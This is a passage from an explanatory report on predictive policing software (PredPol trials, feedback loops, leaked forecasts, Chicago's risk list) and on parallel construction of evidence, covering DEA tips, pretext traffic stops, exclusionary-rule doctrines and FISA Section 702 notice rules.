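| Area | Crimes inside the algorithm's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes | Expected from random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
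| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm missed more than 90% of crimes everywhere, but its boxes covered only about 0.1% of the land in Kent and 1.3% in Southwest, so it did far better than chance. It also predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts. The analysts were not very hard to beat, though, because they did about as well as a map that counts the past week's crimes. In Southwest, 62% of the algorithm's boxes were in the same places thirty days later, compared with 3% of the analyst's. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from repeatedly choosing places where crime is chronic, which a count of the past year's crimes would also find.

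The evidence that the software prevented crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues estimated that every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's boxes meant one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes per division each week, a fall of 7.4% compared with no patrols in the boxes at all. The estimated effect of patrols in the analysts' boxes was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. The researchers randomised the maps but not the patrol time. Officers visited boxes when they had time to spare, which is more often on quiet days, so some link between longer patrols and less crime would appear even if the patrols prevented nothing.

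The trial's published totals allow a simpler comparison that relies only on random assignment. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 of the target crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's maps and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm's maps and 8.9 with the analyst's. A trial of this size could easily miss a real difference of a few per cent, so these totals don't show that the software failed. They leave open whether patrols that followed the software prevented more crime than patrols that followed an analyst.

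All seven authors had an interest in the outcome. George Mohler and P. Jeffrey Brantingham had co-founded PredPol, and they and three other authors held stock in it, as disclosed in the paper. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. These interests don't make the results wrong, and the study was better designed than most in policing, but a police chief deciding whether to buy the software had little independent evidence to compare it with.

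### How patrols feed the forecast

Police learn about some crimes from residents' reports and about others when officers come across them. If a forecast sends officers to a neighbourhood, the crimes they discover there become data for the next forecast, while crimes in a neighbourhood without patrols stay out of the records unless somebody reports them. The forecast can then seem accurate because it influenced where officers looked for crime.

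*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such loops with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, and the urn holds a ball for every crime on record, marked with its neighbourhood. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood marked on it. If he finds a crime there, he adds another ball for that neighbourhood.

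If crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, the urn settles at a random mix instead of half and half, depending on the balls it started with and on early luck. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, draws from the urn eventually send him to B practically every day.

The size of the distortion along the way follows from the rule for adding balls. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of balls for each neighbourhood, and λ_A and λ_B the chances that an officer who visits finds a crime (so λ has a slightly different meaning here than in PredPol's formula). The officer goes to A with probability n_A/(n_A + n_B), so A gains λ_A·n_A/(n_A + n_B) balls a day on average, and B gains λ_B·n_B/(n_A + n_B). The denominators are identical. In percentage terms, then, A's pile grows λ_A/λ_B times as fast as B's, and the average path is

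n_A/n_A(0) = (n_B/n_B(0))^(λ_A/λ_B)

where n_A(0) and n_B(0) are the starting numbers. Suppose that crime is 25% more common in A, so that the ratio is 1.25 and A's true share of crime is 56%, and that each neighbourhood starts with 10 records.

| Records for B | Records for A | A's share of all records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | about 180 | 64% |
| 1,000 | about 3,160 | 76% |
| 10,000 | about 56,200 | 85% |

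In the third row, A has a quarter more crime than B but more than three times as much recorded crime. Collecting more data makes this distortion worse. These figures are averages, and with so few records at the start, chance could put B ahead for a long time.

Ensign and colleagues assume that each neighbourhood should receive police in proportion to its crime. A commander with few officers and a lot of burglary might disagree, because concentrating on the worse neighbourhood could be the best way to prevent crime, even if the difference in crime is modest. But the commander would still need to know how large the difference is, and the records no longer reliably show this.

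The loop does not arise if residents supply all the data, because they report crimes no matter where the officer is sent. In the example, A's share of the records would then settle at the true 56%. If reports and discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts it at about 58%, a fairly small error. Both figures assume that people in the two neighbourhoods are equally willing to call the police. If they aren't, the forecast will be wrong, but it won't keep getting worse unless the patrols change how often people call. When the researchers ran PredPol's algorithm on data from Oakland, California, its forecasts still seemed vulnerable to the loop even when many resident reports were included.

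They also propose a remedy that needs no access to the software's code. If patrols go to A on 90% of days and to B on 10%, police should discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B before passing the data to the software. In their simulations, this brought forecasts back to the true rates. The police must know how often the forecast sends officers to each place and keep officers' discoveries separate from the public's reports.

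Feedback between police records and predictions should be strongest for drug offences, since a drug deal rarely has a victim who calls the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to Oakland's police records. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a model of the city's population. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. The algorithm concentrated on areas already over-represented in the police records. It would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

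Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back in. The forecast rate in the targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because they didn't measure the 20%, the experiment shows what the algorithm does with such data, but not how much extra crime patrols find.

PredPol replied that the study tested a use the company avoided. Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, as saying that the company did not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good reply for burglary, since victims often call the police. Only the forecasts themselves could show whether PredPol's customers followed the same rule.

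### Forecasts on an open server

Gizmodo found that a page on the Los Angeles police website linked to PredPol's cloud storage, which had no password. Gizmodo and the investigative news site The Markup downloaded more than seven million predictions from it. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed 5.9 million of them, which had gone to 38 American police agencies between 2018 and early 2021.

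Four of the agencies had used the software to predict drug crimes, and in Piscataway, New Jersey, it produced nearly 9,600 such predictions. MacDonald replied that the company advised departments against this during setup, and that they decided for themselves what to add later. Piscataway's police chief did not recall any such advice.

In most of the 38 jurisdictions, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions were poorer and had larger Black and Latino populations than the jurisdiction as a whole. In Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 predictions over 29 months for one low-income housing complex, and 154 for a mostly white area about four miles away. Adam Schuessler, Elgin's deputy police chief, likened the result to "bias-by-proxy". His department was the only one of the 38 agencies to express concern.

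MacDonald did not dispute that the predictions were genuine, though he called the data incomplete and erroneous. He argued that the software followed reported crime and so directed police to the people most at risk of becoming victims. The leaked maps can't show whether he was right. If residents of poorer areas suffer more burglaries, an accurate forecast will send more patrols there. However, police recorded only a minority of crimes, and the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics has repeatedly found that white victims are less likely to report violence than Black or Latino victims. Some of the difference between neighbourhoods could therefore reflect how often residents report crime.

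The company's founders had studied the disparity themselves. In a 2018 paper, a team led by one of them calculated that in Indianapolis the software would have subjected Latino residents to two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents to 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found an adjustment that evened out the predictions but made them somewhat less accurate. According to MacDonald, the company did not adopt it, because it would have reduced the protection of vulnerable neighbourhoods, and did not send the study to its customers, because it was independent academic work.

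To find out what police did with the forecasts, reporters made more than 100 public-records requests to 43 agencies. PredPol's software logged when officers visited each box and for how long, which the company called "dosage". The Markup (2021) reported in its methodology that nearly every agency refused to release this data, many because, they said, they had stopped using PredPol and could no longer access it. If a vendor holds the only log of how police used its software, both the police and outsiders can lose access to it when the subscription ends.

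Eleven agencies supplied arrest records. Arrests were more common in the neighbourhoods with the most predictions, but on any given day the arrest rate was about the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there. This weakens both PredPol's claim that patrols in the areas it flagged would lead to fewer arrests and critics' warning of a feedback loop, which requires officers to go where the software sends them and find more crime. Officers often seem not to have gone, and logs in Los Angeles showed that they spent less than a minute at most of the predicted locations. The feedback loop is therefore a well-founded concern about the method, but nobody has shown that it occurred in a city that used PredPol.

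The investigation also shows how little a defendant could have learned about whether a forecast led to their arrest. In February 2019 a Los Angeles officer stopped Corey Moses for smoking in a non-smoking area near a train station, found a warrant for an unpaid fare-evasion fine and jailed him for the night. PredPol had forecast crime there for that time. The police didn't answer when reporters asked whether the forecast had brought the officer to the station. The National District Attorneys Association asked a small sample of its members and found none who had heard of the software being part of a case. Prosecutors probably wouldn't know if a forecast had led to an arrest.

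### The check in Plainfield

Testing the forecasts requires three sets of records: the predictions, the crimes later reported, and officers' visits, since a visit may have prevented a crime. Only the police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000, released visit records covering more than a couple of days. The records showed so few visits that the reporters at first assumed the data were incomplete. Officials explained that the department had paid for the software and fed it data but hardly ever used it to direct patrols.

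Plainfield was a convenient place to test the software because patrols could not have prevented many of the predicted crimes. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018 with crime reports and counted those that matched a reported crime of the right type, in the right place and during the right shift. Fewer than 100 matched, or less than half a per cent. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

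These percentages make the software look worse than it was. It issued about 80 predictions a day, while the city recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the whole period, a little over one a day. Even if it had matched every crime once, its success rate would have been about 1.4%. A better measure is the share of crimes that it predicted. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) puts this at 34 of the 336, or 10%. That is about what the algorithm achieved in Maidstone, but the software used many more boxes for a small city. The reporters had also enlarged each box from 500 to 600 feet across, in the software's favor. They judged it slightly better than choosing locations at random.

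Results from one small city can't show how PredPol performed in Los Angeles, and some of the predictions might have matched crimes that nobody reported. The company had told police in Elgin that the software might not work particularly well in places with little crime. Ana Lalley, Elgin's police chief, wrote in a 2019 thesis that her officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions. If they were right, even fairly accurate software might not be worth buying.

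Other customers reached similar conclusions without publishing any figures. A lieutenant in Milpitas, California, called the software "time consuming and impractical" in 2014, a year after his department signed up. Los Angeles, the first city to use it, dropped it in 2020, citing its budget, after the police department's inspector general could not determine whether it worked. By the time of the 2021 investigation, only 15 of the 38 agencies were still customers, and two of those had stopped using it. Plainfield had paid $20,500 for its first year and $15,500 for an extension. Captain David Guarino thought the money might have been better spent on the department's summer mentoring programme.

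PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, closed at the end of 2023. It never responded to the Plainfield findings.

### Chicago's list of people

Predictions about individuals have more serious consequences because police act on named people. In 2013 Chicago's police began using the Strategic Subjects List, which ranked people by their risk of becoming homicide victims. The first version used only two counts, both drawn from the previous five years of arrest records: how many people someone had been arrested with who were later killed, and how many of that person's fellow arrestees had been arrested with somebody who was later killed. The risk score rose at an increasing rate as these links accumulated. Some people scored thousands of times the general public's risk. The developers did not trust these results, so they capped the score at "500+".

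*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the pilot. The researchers had far better access than the reporters who studied PredPol. The police gave them data on 873,281 people with arrest records and let them conduct 43 interviews with district commanders or their deputies and attend 17 internal performance meetings. But the police refused to choose at random who went on the list, so the researchers compared the 426 people on it with others who had similar scores and arrest histories but had been left off. This was often because a district had too many high-scoring people or staff had used their discretion.

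People on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed over the following year. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list came out, but the researchers found a similar fall when they assumed an earlier release date, so the decline had already begun. The people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to look for suspects in unsolved shootings.

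Matching cannot rule out other explanations. The people on the list still had somewhat higher scores than the comparison group, though the researchers adjusted for this, and police staff may have picked them for reasons that no database recorded. But if the researchers' suggestion is right, police were using a list meant to identify possible victims as a source of investigative leads. A man whom detectives looked at because of his score would have as much reason to want to know about it as Ray Dunn had with the face search.

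The pilot was a poor test of whether prediction can prevent violence, because the police did little with the predictions. Commanders received no specific guidance on what to do with the names. In more than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers watched, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts told officers to visit people on the list, or approach them if they happened to see them. Robert McDaniel, whose story Lum and Isaac tell, was 22 when a police commander arrived unannounced to warn him against committing further crimes. He had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police.

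Better guidance would not have solved the problem of low base rates. Saunders and colleagues note that even someone at very high risk might have a 1% chance of being killed in a given year. On a list of such people, about 99 of every 100 would therefore not be killed that year. That error rate may be acceptable if the people listed are offered jobs or counselling, but it is much harder to defend if the police visit them repeatedly.

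The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, sent deputies to check on people on its list more than 12,500 times, according to a 2020 Tampa Bay Times investigation. At least one in ten of those people was a minor, and many of the young people had only one or two arrests.

### Prediction under other names

In 2021 Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies predictive policing, expected large technology companies to keep selling crime forecasts within bigger products but drop the name "predictive policing". That would make it harder for outsiders to tell which police departments were using them. When Geolitica closed, its customers moved to SoundThinking's patrol-planning product, and SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, hired its engineers. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code. It had, however, bought HunchLab, a competing prediction program,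 in 2018. Geolitica had also begun selling software without forecasts, including its cheapest package, which police in San Ramon, California, used to analyse their patrols.

Some newer tools are used to find out why crime concentrates in a place. Risk terrain modelling, which researchers at Rutgers University developed, combines crime reports with land-use data. In Newark, New Jersey, it showed that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A local housing organisation used the results to decide where to build affordable homes, and community groups turned some of the lots into well-lit green spaces, which do less harm than police patrols if the forecast is wrong.

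Agencies other than local police now do some of the person-based prediction in the United States. If local officers stop a driver on a tip from the Border Patrol's financial analysis, the driver has no obvious way to find out why. Such stops are harder to investigate than PredPol was, because even a complete set of the local force's arrest records might not show where the tip came from.

Amnesty International UK's February 2025 report, *Automated Racism*, found that almost three-quarters of UK police forces used technology that tries to predict crime. Amnesty argued that these systems rely on discriminatory data and called for a ban. It also published a map showing which forces use such tools and which tools they use. Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing* defines the systems as covering both places and individuals. A map of burglary hot spots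 and a risk score for a named person need very different safeguards.

Amnesty's map is useful to residents, but they would also need each force's predictions and visit logs to repeat the Plainfield check. Dutch state auditors have examined a police prediction system. The EU has banned some predictions about individuals, but its rules do not bind British police.

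## How parallel construction hides where evidence came from

A local officer who gets a Border Patrol tip about a driver can follow the car until the driver changes lanes without signalling, then pull it over and look for a reason to search it. The officer's report can truthfully begin with the lane change, so the driver's lawyer will look for faults in the stop and has no reason to ask whether software flagged the driver's finances.

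Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side*, published in January 2018, defines parallel construction as a deliberate effort by the authorities to hide where evidence came from by giving a different account of how they found it. Because the definition requires intent, an officer who forgets to mention a search has not practised parallel construction, although the defendant may know just as little about the evidence's source. The definition doesn't require a false statement or an illegal source. The lane change cited for a traffic stop may be real, and the hidden source may be an informant or a wiretap that a judge approved.

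### The Special Operations Division

Parallel construction became widely known in August 2013, when the Reuters journalists John Shiffman and Kristina Cooke reported on the Special Operations Division of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The division gave police across the country tips from intelligence intercepts, wiretaps, informants and a large database of phone records, and the DEA trained agents to "recreate" the investigative trail to hide where a tip had come from. Little Green Footballs' *U.S. Directs Agents to Cover Up Program Used to Investigate Americans* reprints a passage in which two senior DEA officials defended this as a legal technique that agents used almost daily.

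The DEA's Special Operations Division was already publicly known when Reuters reported on its use of parallel construction. emptywheel's *About the Reuters DEA Special Operations Division Story*, a blog post from the same day, noted that a web search for the division's name returned some 289,000 results. The practice still surprised people. Nancy Gertner, a federal judge from 1994 to 2011, said she had "never heard of anything like this at all", according to The Week's *The DEA is secretly spying on you, too*.

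The DEA set up the division in 1994 because drug cartels worked across many cities and countries, while each DEA office saw only part of their activity. Derek Maltz, a former head of the division, told Human Rights Watch that it brought together staff from perhaps 30 agencies, including British, Canadian and Australian ones. One of its main jobs was to compare phone numbers from different investigations. The division also drew on a programme that, as USA Today revealed in 2015, had logged virtually all calls from the United States to as many as 116 countries. The Justice Department reportedly ended that programme in September 2013.

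As early as 1976, a committee of intelligence officials worried in a report that defendants in drug cases would use court motions to expose secret surveillance methods. A 1983 document proposed helping drug agencies "develop evidence independently" to build a "firebreak" between the courtroom and the intelligence source.

DEA training material obtained by the journalist CJ Ciaramella explains parallel construction by comparing drug cases with military operations. Soldiers who locate Osama bin Laden's satellite phone can fire a missile without proving anything to a court, whereas DEA agents must prove their case to a jury while protecting the sources that other agencies share with them. If each shared tip ended up in a court file, intelligence agencies would probably share fewer of them, and some drug shipments would get through. But this explains only why agencies want to keep sources from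 the public, and courts can do that without keeping them from the judge.

Reuters, as quoted by EFF, reported that a 350-word entry in the Internal Revenue Service's manual instructed agents to leave tips from the Drug Enforcement Administration's Special Operations Division out of affidavits, court proceedings and investigative files. The entry was online in 2005 and 2006. Leaving the tips out of affidavits hid them from the judges who issue warrants as well as from defendants.

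### From a tip to a case file

Traffic stops are the best-documented form of parallel construction. Officers call them wall stops or whisper stops, and they usually go like this:

1. An agency learns something from a source it wants to protect, such as an intercepted call, a bulk database or an informant.
2. It passes on just enough for another force to act. A former federal agent told Reuters that the tip might consist of nothing more than a truck stop, a time and a vehicle to watch for. Some written alerts tell officers to "develop your own probable cause".
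3. A local officer follows the vehicle until the driver breaks a traffic rule. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), the officer may then stop it whatever the real motive. The officer asks for permission to search, or brings a dog to sniff for drugs, which the Supreme Court does not count as a search.
4. The officer finds the drugs and writes a report that begins with the traffic offence.

Courts have tolerated elaborate versions of parallel construction. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld an operation in which the government staged a traffic accident, a theft of the suspect's car and a high-speed chase to hide DEA surveillance. In a later case the same court upheld a stop even though the officer had falsely told the driver he had seen a traffic violation. Judge Marsha Berzon agreed that precedent required this result, but wrote that such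 precedents "enable artifice and abuse by law enforcement", with a disproportionate effect on racial minorities.

Police can also get the same evidence twice by other means. In *United States v. Grobstein*, a New Mexico case, defence lawyers used security video from the Albuquerque bus station to allege that a DEA agent had secretly searched luggage during a layover, then asked a passenger for consent to search his bag as if for the first time. Phone records are even easier to get twice, because American police don't need a warrant for them. The DEA had access to an enormous store of AT&T call records through a programme called Hemisphere, and a government presentation explained that agents could subpoena records they had already found there. The subpoena then appears to be the source of the records.

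Software suits parallel construction because an officer can get a name or a location from it without involving a witness who might later testify. In a hypothetical example from Human Rights Watch, police identify a robber from a shop's security video with a flawed face-recognition program, send an informant to talk to him and present that conversation as the start of the case. No judge would then ask how often the program names the wrong person. Traffic stops also hide errors, because if a tip leads to a car with nothing in it, the driver goes home with a warning and no court hears about it. Judges see the tips that worked, so even a poor source can look reliable to anyone who learns about it from prosecutions.

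### How common it is

Human Rights Watch investigated the practice from April 2016 to October 2017. It read rulings, transcripts and other records from 95 federal and state cases, and interviewed 24 defence lawyers, current and former officials and civil-society experts. It also examined several hundred pages of government documents, many of which journalists and civil-liberties groups had obtained through records requests. In January 2017 it sent its own requests to 22 federal agencies, many of which had not given a final answer by publication. The Justice Department declined an interview, and the DEA declined to comment.

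This design can show that the practice exists and how it works, but not how often agencies use it. The researchers found their cases through defence lawyers, press coverage, database searches and the ACLU, so somebody had already noticed something odd or a court had written about it. Searches for terms such as "wall stop" turned up dozens of published opinions, the earliest about stops in 1985. Such searches would miss unpublished rulings, cases where the defendant pleaded guilty before a judge wrote anything and, above all, cases where the concealment succeeded.

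Two former officials described how often parallel construction is used in ways that seem to conflict but could both be right. Robert Litt, a former general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, said he was confident that agencies used it in only a small minority of criminal cases. Arthur Rizer, a former federal prosecutor who worked at the Special Operations Division from 2010 to 2013, said that using the division's tips in American prosecutions was "a daily affair". One case a day is 365 a year, or about half of one per cent of the 66,662 federal defendants in the Sentencing Commission's 2025 figures. The division could have supplied tips for several cases a day, many of them in state courts, and still have been involved in only a small share of the total.

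Most known wall stops involved large quantities of drugs, but a few did not. In Louisiana, a DEA tip led to a man carrying about five pounds of marijuana. In Wyoming, police stopped a driver for speeding, an admitted pretext, and found ten grams of methamphetamine and a kitchen spoon apparently used to heat it.

### The legal argument for a second source

The government has not published a full legal defence of parallel construction. Human Rights Watch pieced one together from training documents, court transcripts, a 2017 submission to Congress and its correspondence with Litt. The defence rests mainly on exceptions to the exclusionary rule. Litt argues that defendants may challenge evidence that came directly or indirectly from an illegal act, but have no general right to challenge government activity that didn't lead to the evidence. On this view, if police found the drugs through a lawful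 stop, whatever happened earlier is irrelevant.

The most important exception is for evidence from an independent source. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents who suspected that a Boston warehouse held drugs forced their way in without a warrant and saw bales wrapped in burlap. They left, applied for a warrant without mentioning the entry, and came back and seized 270 bales of marijuana. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could use the marijuana if the search under the warrant was genuinely independent of the break-in. It would not be independent if what the agents saw had prompted them to seek the warrant, or if information from the break-in had affected the magistrate's decision to issue it. Prosecutors had to prove independence, and the Court sent the case back because the trial court had not decided whether the agents would have sought the warrant if they had not broken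 in.

A wall stop fails this test almost by definition, since the trooper follows the van and waits for a traffic offence only because of the tip. *Whren* doesn't help the prosecution, because the Court decided when an officer may stop a car and did not consider whether earlier illegality had led the officer to it. If the tip came from a lawful source, there is no illegality to cure and prosecutors don't need the exception.

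In December 2013, a federal prosecutor in California, S. Waqar Hasib, defended parallel construction in *United States v. Lara*, a drug case. The defence wanted to see DEA subpoenas that it feared had gathered more phone data than the government admitted, or had served to hide other surveillance. Judge Elizabeth Laporte said she was "very disturbed" by reports of agents getting information one way and then replicating it without telling the court. Hasib agreed that misstating a source in an affidavit would be a problem, but thought it entirely different to use one technique and then another to re-create what the first had found. Laporte asked about an illegal search followed by a legal one that happened only because of what the illegal search had revealed. Hasib answered that this was the independent-source doctrine and that he had no concern about it.

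Her example is what *Murray* excludes, because the illegal search prompted the legal one. Hasib still won the motion. Laporte said, "I have to say that I wonder," but she found no showing that the government had hidden a source in this case and let it keep the subpoenas.

A conviction may be overturned if a judge learns that police hid the source of their evidence. In *Arizona v. Wakil*, police put a tracking device on the defendant's rental car without a warrant and used a whisper stop, a traffic stop made on a pretext, to hide this. They supposedly stopped the car because something was improperly attached to the windscreen. The pretext emerged only during proceedings in a federal court. Prosecutors argued that the windscreen gave police an independent basis for the stop, but the state judge rejected that argument and overturned the conviction.

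Inevitable discovery is a separate exception, for evidence that police would have found lawfully anyway. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a suspect led police to a murdered girl's body after officers questioned him improperly. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence because some 200 volunteers were already searching the area and moving towards the body. To use the same argument for a wall stop, prosecutors would have to show that an officer would have stopped and searched this van without the tip. That would be hard if, as Rizer told Human Rights Watch, a stop in which police find, say, 20 kilograms of drugs is unlikely to have been random.

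Prosecutors can also argue attenuation, meaning that the link between the illegal act and the evidence is too weak to matter. A driver's speeding gives them some support because police didn't cause it. But the argument is weaker when officers arranged the stop to exploit a tip than when the connection was accidental, because they deliberately created a short link between the illegal act and the evidence.

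The government also defends parallel construction as a way to protect informants. DEA training documents cite *Scher v. United States* (1938). In that case, officers received a confidential tip about illegal liquor, followed the suspect's car and then acted on what they saw and heard. The Supreme Court held that the source of the tip was unimportant to the defence, because the officers' own observations justified the search. This is the closest precedent for a wall stop. Litt also mentioned *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), which recognised that the government may withhold an informant's name. But the court reversed Roviaro's conviction, because the informant had taken part in the drug deal and might have been a useful witness.

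These cases are good authority for hiding an informant's identity, since exposure could get the person killed. They are weaker authority for hiding a database or program, because exposing one carries no such danger, though criminals who learned how it worked might evade it. *Scher* also did not involve a tip from an illegal search, and in *Roviaro* a court weighed the informant's safety against the defendant's needs.

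The larger objection applies to all of these doctrines. Applying them means deciding from the facts what prompted the warrant, what police would have found anyway, or how much a defendant needs a name. Judges are supposed to decide these questions after hearing both sides. If officials decide privately that a second source is independent and then disclose only that source, they have ruled on their own conduct. Even in *Murray*, where the agents had also left their break-in out of the warrant application, the courts could apply the test only because the break-in came to light.

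Rizer says that the Special Operations Division's staff took great care to break no laws, and that the real problem was how much the laws allowed. Even if that is true, conscientious officials can misjudge a hard legal question, and they have an interest in the answer. Evidence can also be kept secret without leaving officials to judge alone. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, judges can examine secret material in closed hearings and approve a summary for the defence. One DEA training document mentions using that act, together with a "Taint Review Team", as part of parallel construction, which may mean that lawyers or judges sometimes look at the hidden source. The document doesn't show how often they do, or what they see.

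### What prosecutors answer when the defence asks

A defence lawyer who suspects a hidden source can ask the judge to order disclosure. In the cases Human Rights Watch reviewed, prosecutors rarely answered with a plain yes or no.

Prosecutors often replied that the defence was speculating. Syed Ali, a Texas shop owner accused of selling synthetic marijuana, had first come to the FBI's attention in a terrorism investigation, though he was never charged with terrorism. When his lawyer asked whether intelligence surveillance lay behind the case, prosecutors called the request an "impermissible speculative fishing expedition" and said he had offered no evidence. That answer is reasonable in an ordinary case, because courts can't search every agency's files whenever a defendant is curious, but parallel construction removes the evidence a defendant would need to support the suspicion.

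Litt thinks that defendants should still have to make some positive showing before prosecutors must check with the intelligence agencies. Jessica Carmichael, a defence lawyer, suggests a less burdensome approach, in which a judge who sees something unusual in how a case began could order answers to a few specific questions and go further only if those answers warrant it. Something like this happened in *United States v. Collins*, a case about online attacks by the activist network Anonymous. Judge Liam O'Grady asked why prosecutors could not simply ask the National Security Agency (NSA), and told them, "You're acting like this is climbing Mount Everest." They agreed to make an initial inquiry. Plea bargains resolved most of the case soon afterwards.

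Prosecutors also argue that the information would be irrelevant. In *United States v. Daoud*, they argued that the defendant had to show that the material would "significantly alter the quantum of proof in his favor". That test is sensible for evidence about guilt but works poorly for evidence about a search, because an illegal search can turn up sound proof of a crime. The defendant argues that the jury should not hear that proof.

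Prosecutors have also said that the material belongs to someone else. In *United States v. Simmons*, a New York homicide and drug case, they maintained that the NSA "is not part of the prosecution team" whose files the Brady duty covers. Carmichael replies that an agency joins the team when it supplies evidence, however far back in the chain. The prosecutors in *Simmons* added that they had no reason to believe that any evidence had come from the NSA. They may well have been sincere, but the Special Operations Division typically did not tell even prosecutors where its tips originated, so a prosecutor could be unaware of a source that had been used.

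The last answer depends on the word "use". In *United States v. Thomas*, a terrorism case in Pennsylvania, prosecutors said that the defence was entitled to learn about a surveillance technique only if the government was using evidence gathered with it. If using evidence means showing it to the jury, a tip that led to everything the jury saw would not count as used. In *United States v. Sedaghaty*, a prosecutor was asked whether the government already had certain foreign bank records, and said that it would not have gone to court for them "if we had records that we could use in court at the trial". The public defender, Steven Wax, pointed out to the judge that the prosecutor had not said the government had no records.

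### The duty to give notice of surveillance

For some kinds of surveillance, Congress has set disclosure rules that don't depend on what the prosecutor considers relevant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets a special court approve spying on foreign powers and their agents. The U.S. Code section headed *Use of information* requires the government to notify a person before using against them, in any court, information "obtained or derived from" electronic surveillance of them under the act. State prosecutors have the same duty. The defendant can then ask a judge to suppress the evidence. If the Attorney General swears that an open hearing would harm national security, the judge reviews the surveillance papers privately and may show the defendant parts of them only if necessary to decide whether the surveillance was legal.

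Most of the disputes have been over Section 702 of the act, which Congress added in 2008. It let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad under a general approval lasting up to a year, without a court order for each target. The government also collects the messages Americans send to those foreigners. The notice rule covers Section 702, but when the government must give notice depends on what "derived from" means.

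Federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan, and prosecutors notified him of surveillance under an individual FISA order. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and was sentenced to 180 months in prison. The government revealed only after his sentencing that some of the evidence from that surveillance had itself come from earlier, warrantless collection under Section 702, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). The judge let him withdraw his plea and described the original notice as misleading. In another case from those years, the government explained that it "had not considered the particular question" of whether evidence from an individual order could also be derived from Section 702.

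Learning about the surveillance allowed Hasbajrami to challenge it, but he has not succeeded in getting the evidence suppressed. He lost his first attempt and pleaded guilty again while keeping his right to appeal. In February 2025, after the appeals court had sent the case back, a district judge became the first to hold that the government needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American's messages. The judge still let the evidence stand, because agents in 2011 had relied in good faith on procedures that a court had approved. A second appeal was pending in March 2026.

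In July 2017 Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that officials decide whether evidence is "derived from" Section 702 by an analysis like the one courts apply for the exclusionary rule. He cited the exceptions for independent sources, inevitable discovery and attenuation. This makes the notice rule circular. Suppose Section 702 data leads the FBI to a man, and agents then subpoena his phone records. If government lawyers conclude that the subpoena was an independent source, the records are not "derived", so the man receives no notice. Without notice he can't ask a judge whether the lawyers were right.

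The statute also doesn't cover surveillance that the government carries out abroad under Executive Order 12333, and officials have indicated that they see no duty to notify defendants about it. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that the Fourth Amendment itself requires notice when prosecutors intend to use information obtained or derived from foreign-intelligence surveillance of the defendant. The court upheld the convictions, and under its ruling government lawyers still decide initially what counts as derived.

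A different federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 3504, lets the defence start the process. If a party claims that evidence is inadmissible because it came from illegal electronic surveillance, the government must affirm or deny that the illegal act occurred. On paper, this rules out some evasive answers, but courts expect the defendant to offer some basis for the claim, so a defendant who can only speculate may still get no answer. The law also covers only unlawful acts, so officials who believe a programme is legal may think they have nothing to admit.

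Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, but existing court orders stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court reportedly approved a one-year programme in March, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) describes a push by senior Democrats on the intelligence committees to renew the law before the new Congress arrives. As of November 18, lawmakers had not settled whether to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

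Defendants should not lose their right to notice in the meantime, because the transition rules in the *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* keep the provisions on using Section 702 information in force for what the government has already collected. Congress is mainly debating a different safeguard, which would require agencies to get a warrant before searching the data for information about Americans. FBI statistics show that such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. With a warrant requirement, a judge would review each search that needed one, but a defendant would still depend on the notice rule to find out that the search had happened.

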